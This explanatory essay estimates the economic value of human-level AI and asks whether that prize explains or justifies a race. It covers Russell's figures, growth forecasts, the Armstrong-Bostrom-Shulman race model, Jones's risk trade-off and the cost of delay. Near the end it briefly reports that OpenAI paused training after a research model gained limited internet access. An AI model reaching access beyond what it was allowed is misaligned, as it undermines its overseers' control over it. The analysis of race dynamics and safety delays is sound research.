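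Doubling computing power raises output by half if computers already do as much work as the whole human workforce, and by 91% if they do ten times as much. To make the economy ten times as large as it would be with human workers alone, computers have to do about nine times as much work as the human workforce. If they start out doing the same amount, reaching that point takes a little over three years if computing power doubles every year and 16 years if it doubles every five. For physical work, robots and raw materials would also have to keep pace.

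In this model, a worker's wage equals the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. Wages don't have to fall to zero, but labour's share of total income approaches zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people stays roughly fixed. Restrepo therefore supports Russell's view that human-level AI could multiply output, but not the assumption that everyone would get an equal share. Without redistribution, most of the extra income would go to the owners of computers.

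Restrepo's model has no timetable, so it cannot provide a present value. *GATE* (2025) describes a model meant to cover the transition by linking AI development, automation and investment. The model includes the costs of quickly building up computing power and other capital, and these costs would delay the gains.

At the top of the range, growth of 30% a year would multiply world output by 9.87, the increase in Russell's scenario, in less than nine years. Tom Davidson uses that rate to define "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The argument for such growth is that AI workers would produce more computers and robots, which would do more work and research, which would speed up production again. For this to happen, AI would have to do nearly all work, including physical work and invention, and energy, factories and regulation could not hold the process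 back for long. The 0.1-point forecast assumes none of this. Much of the 300-fold spread therefore reflects different assumptions about what AI can do, although economists who expect human-level AI also disagree about how soon it would affect the economy.

Most economists do not expect exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Forecasting Research, economists gave it a 14% chance. They thought it could greatly increase both growth and inequality. They gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI could already run research laboratories with some human help.

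### The estimates side by side

A growth forecast describes how fast GDP, a flow, increases. Converting it into a present value, which is a stock, requires a starting level of GDP, a number of years and a discount rate.

| Estimate | Amount | Flow or stock | AI assumed | Whose gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | $2.2 million trillion | Stock | Far beyond human level | Humanity, through survival |
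| Russell, 2019 | $13,500 trillion | Stock | Human-level, with robots | Humanity, through income |
| SpaceX, 2026 (AI only) | $26.5 trillion a year | Flow | AI products, mostly for businesses | Sellers, as maximum revenue |
| Anthropic, reported in 2026 | Over $30 trillion a year | Flow | AI that replaces workers | Sellers, as maximum revenue |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Almost $7 trillion a year | Flow | Generative AI in wide use | World economy |
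| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.1 points a year for ten years | Growth of a flow | The AI of 2023 | US economy |
| OECD | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year | Growth of a flow | Current AI, with expanded abilities at the top of the range | G7 economies |
| RAND, 2025 | 3.8 points a year on average, median 2.6 | Difference in growth of a flow | Autonomous AI compared with assistive AI | Whole economy |
| Restrepo, 2025 | No amount | Flow | Human-level | Whole economy, with labour's share approaching zero |
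| Davidson, 2021 | Growth of 30% a year or more | Growth of a flow | AI that does nearly all work, including research | World economy |

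## Does the size of the prize explain or justify a race?

People have used Russell's figure both to warn about AI and to argue for building it. In *Human Compatible*, he used it to explain why companies and countries were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI research, and called even those sums "minuscule" compared with the prize. Four years later, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, he rounded the figure to $14 quadrillion and called the prize a "gigantic magnet" that pulls harder the closer AGI gets.

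By December 2025, Russell's figure was $15 quadrillion, in the podcast interview The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). That may be loose rounding, but his formula also gives $15 quadrillion without subtracting the world's existing output ($750 trillion divided by 0.05). Russell said in the interview that the prize should attract more investment as AGI gets closer, because success looks more likely and by-products such as ChatGPT earn money along the way. Discounting adds to this effect, since a nearer prize is worth more today.

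Google DeepMind's long paper on preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the $13,500 trillion figure from Russell's 2022 essay to illustrate how AGI could raise living standards. DeepMind argues that the benefits outweigh the risks if developers take appropriate precautions. Russell and DeepMind agree on the size of the prize and the need for safety, but Russell uses the figure to explain why companies may neglect safety.

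The argument that the prize makes racing sensible has four premises:

1. The prize is huge.
2. Developers can keep much of it.
3. Being first matters.
4. The prize survives haste.

The first three could explain a race, but justifying one also requires the fourth. The size of the prize is the easiest to accept, provided the AI really is human-level. Even the lowest value calculated earlier from Russell's method, $2,300 trillion, is about twenty years of current world output.

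### How much developers could keep

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created for society between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and customers get most of the benefit.

Even 2.2% of Russell's figure is about $300 trillion, or nearly $15 trillion of profit a year. That would easily explain current spending. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that analysts expected US capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Ten years of spending at that rate would have a present value of about $4.8 trillion. If the prize arrived in fifteen years, investors as a group would break even with only a 3.5% chance of getting their 2.2%.

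But 2.2% is an average over ordinary innovations, and the share for AI could be very different. Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may push the share down. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. A company can't charge much more than the cost of computing for something its customers will soon be able to run themselves.

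If the gains from human-level AI arrive slowly, a three-month lead could bring only a modest reward even if the total prize is enormous. Suppose the leader keeps half of the world's extra income for three months and nothing afterwards. If output jumped tenfold overnight, as in Russell's headline calculation, the leader would earn $84 trillion. If the same rise took twenty years, the leader would earn only about $140 billion in those three months, less than a quarter of what US companies are spending in a year.

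In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) argues that the first lab to build AGI won't capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is seeking. A company could capture that money if it used its AI to improve the next one so quickly that nobody caught up. The economist Justin Wolfers expects an unregulated market to give most of the gains to whoever owns the scarce inputs, possibly a single person. But those owners might be chip makers or power companies rather than AI developers.

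Investors don't seem to be counting on $300 trillion. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, about 0.3% of that amount. Investors also don't need a prize that large to justify their spending. DeepMind's paper points out that the world's wage bill is large enough to give companies a strong incentive to automate, even if they never produce Russell's tenfold rise.

### Why being first could make AI less safe

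*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

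A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If anyone's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hurts all teams equally. If a rival builds a working AI, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

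When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

```
safety = lead / e     (but never more than 1)
```

where the lead is the difference in capability between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can always overtake by cutting its own safety, but it will do so only if a riskier victory is better than losing. The leader can therefore afford to be only safe enough that the runner-up prefers to lose. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the risk falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be completely safe.

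Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The table gives new calculations, using their model, of the average risk of disaster when capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
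| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes a race more dangerous, and in every row the risk is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead. But partial knowledge can be worse than full knowledge, because a team that doesn't know how far ahead it is may give up safety unnecessarily.

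The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or how much speed a company gains by neglecting safety. If differences in capability mattered more, all the risks would be lower. The model's more useful result is that the size of the prize makes no difference on its own, since multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves each team's best choice unchanged. That choice depends on how much better it is to win than to let a rival win.

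This weakens the link between Russell's number and a race. His calculation assumes that everyone on Earth gets the same income whoever builds the AI, which is close to zero enmity. Teams that expected this outcome would have little reason to cut safety to finish first. Teams race because they expect the winner to get more money or power than everyone else. Developers could reduce that difference with a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any extremely large profit.

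The model leaves out what people already have. If a disaster also destroys the existing world, a larger prize can make a larger risk seem worthwhile, because that world is then a smaller part of the total at stake.

Governments may care more about power than profit. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Supporters of racing often describe the competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, and that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning. Roussel and Lauwaert (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

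Which side is right depends partly on how likely a disaster is. If it is unlikely and the winner would dominate the loser, racing can be rational for each country. If racing would probably kill everyone, winning isn't worth much. Even then, a single reckless developer could cause the disaster, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some might take that risk if they would otherwise lose.

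### How much risk the prize could justify

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, examined this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society decides how long to use AI before stopping permanently.

Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year. Using AI for another year brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption, but also a 1% chance of losing a year of life. At first, the gain is larger than the expected loss, which is about 6% of a year's consumption. But that loss grows relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

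With logarithmic utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a theta of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4.4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should never start, because a 2% chance of losing six years' consumption outweighs a 10% gain.

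The same utility functions give the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept for Russell's tenfold rise, if the only alternative is never to build the AI. The calculations in the table are new and start from Jones's value for a year of life.

| Theta | Tenfold rise in income | Unlimited income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | 60% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 28% | Any risk below 100% |
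| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

A prize worth quadrillions of dollars seems to justify an extreme gamble only if an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If theta, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth would justify little more risk than a tenfold rise in wealth.

If AI also doubled the years people had left, the acceptable risk with theta at 2 would rise from 13% to 57%, ignoring discounting. This is because people would be risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. This is a serious argument for building the AI, but all these percentages ignore future generations. Giving weight to people not yet born would make the acceptable risk of extinction much lower.

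In later work, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified even if people cared only about themselves. For the US, that would be about $320 billion, roughly half of the expected capital spending on AI. Jones also argues in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article, that the tasks AI can't yet do may delay much of the growth for decades. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, though he finished the article before the company approached him.

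### What a year's delay costs

Even if building the AI at a given risk is better than never building it, that risk may still be far too high if waiting would reduce it. In Russell's calculation, delaying the gains by a year costs $674 trillion, which is one year's extra income and 5% of the total value. Whether the delay is worth that cost depends on how much safer the AI becomes.

Suppose that failure means losing both the prize and the world's existing output. At a 5% discount rate, that output, $76 trillion a year, is worth about $1,520 trillion, which brings the total at stake to $15,000 trillion. The delay then breaks even if it cuts the chance of failure by about 4.5 percentage points (674 divided by 15,000).

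This threshold is rough, because a delay costs nothing if the AI would have failed anyway. The exact threshold is 3.7 points if the chance of failure without a delay is 20%, and 2.1 points if it is 50%. The threshold changes little if the gains arrive more slowly. With a twenty-year phase-in, a year's delay costs only about $340 trillion, but the prize is smaller too.

Those thresholds leave out the value of people's lives. If failure would kill everyone, adding the $75,000 trillion calculated earlier lowers the rough threshold to less than 0.8 points. That total uses the US value of $10 million per life. People with less money can pay less for safety, but scaling the value per life down to the world's average income still gives a threshold of only about 2.5 points.

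In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) makes a related case for slowing down. Asked whether guardrails would mean losing the huge bet that the US economy has made on AI, he answers that Americans should get more comfortable with losing it. He points out that the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible benefits and harms of AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. He thinks the trillions that investors might lose are small by comparison.

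He is right that past investment is a poor reason to hurry. But the comparison doesn't settle whether to slow down, because the benefits that a delay would postpone are also worth quadrillions of dollars. A reader of Matthew Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring worried that a slowdown would also burst an AI bubble and sink the economy. A recession that cost the world 5% of its output for two years would cost about $12 trillion, which is less than a week of the extra income in Russell's scenario.

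The best argument against delay is that people would die whom earlier AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If human-level AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

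However, a delay would have to achieve that reduction. Time alone doesn't make AI safer, and a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. A longer delay also has to reduce the risk by much more. If failure has a 50% chance and would destroy all output, a ten-year delay has to reduce that chance by 27 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 2.1 points for a one-year delay. These figures therefore support a short delay with a clear safety purpose much more strongly than an indefinite one.

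### Does the magnet describe what companies did in 2026?

Investment has grown roughly in line with Russell's metaphor. In 2019 he described tens of billions of dollars a year of AI research and development worldwide, while the $600 billion expected in 2026 is capital spending in the US alone. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the increase is clearly very large. Current demand could also explain it. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and companies normally expand when customers are buying. We can't tell from rising investment whether investors are motivated by the prospect of quadrillions of dollars or by the next few years of sales.

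Russell also says companies can't resist the pull individually. He told AFP in February that he believed the head of every main AI company wanted to "disarm", but that investors would remove anyone who tried to do so alone. Two of the leading companies have since paused some of their work without waiting for their competitors.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has resumed without live internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

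These pauses show that companies can slow down somewhat despite competition, but they are too short to show that a company could stop for a year and keep its investors. In Russell's calculation, postponing the whole prize by six weeks would cost $78 trillion and would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of failure by about half a percentage point. The actual postponement is probably much shorter, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies are still training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
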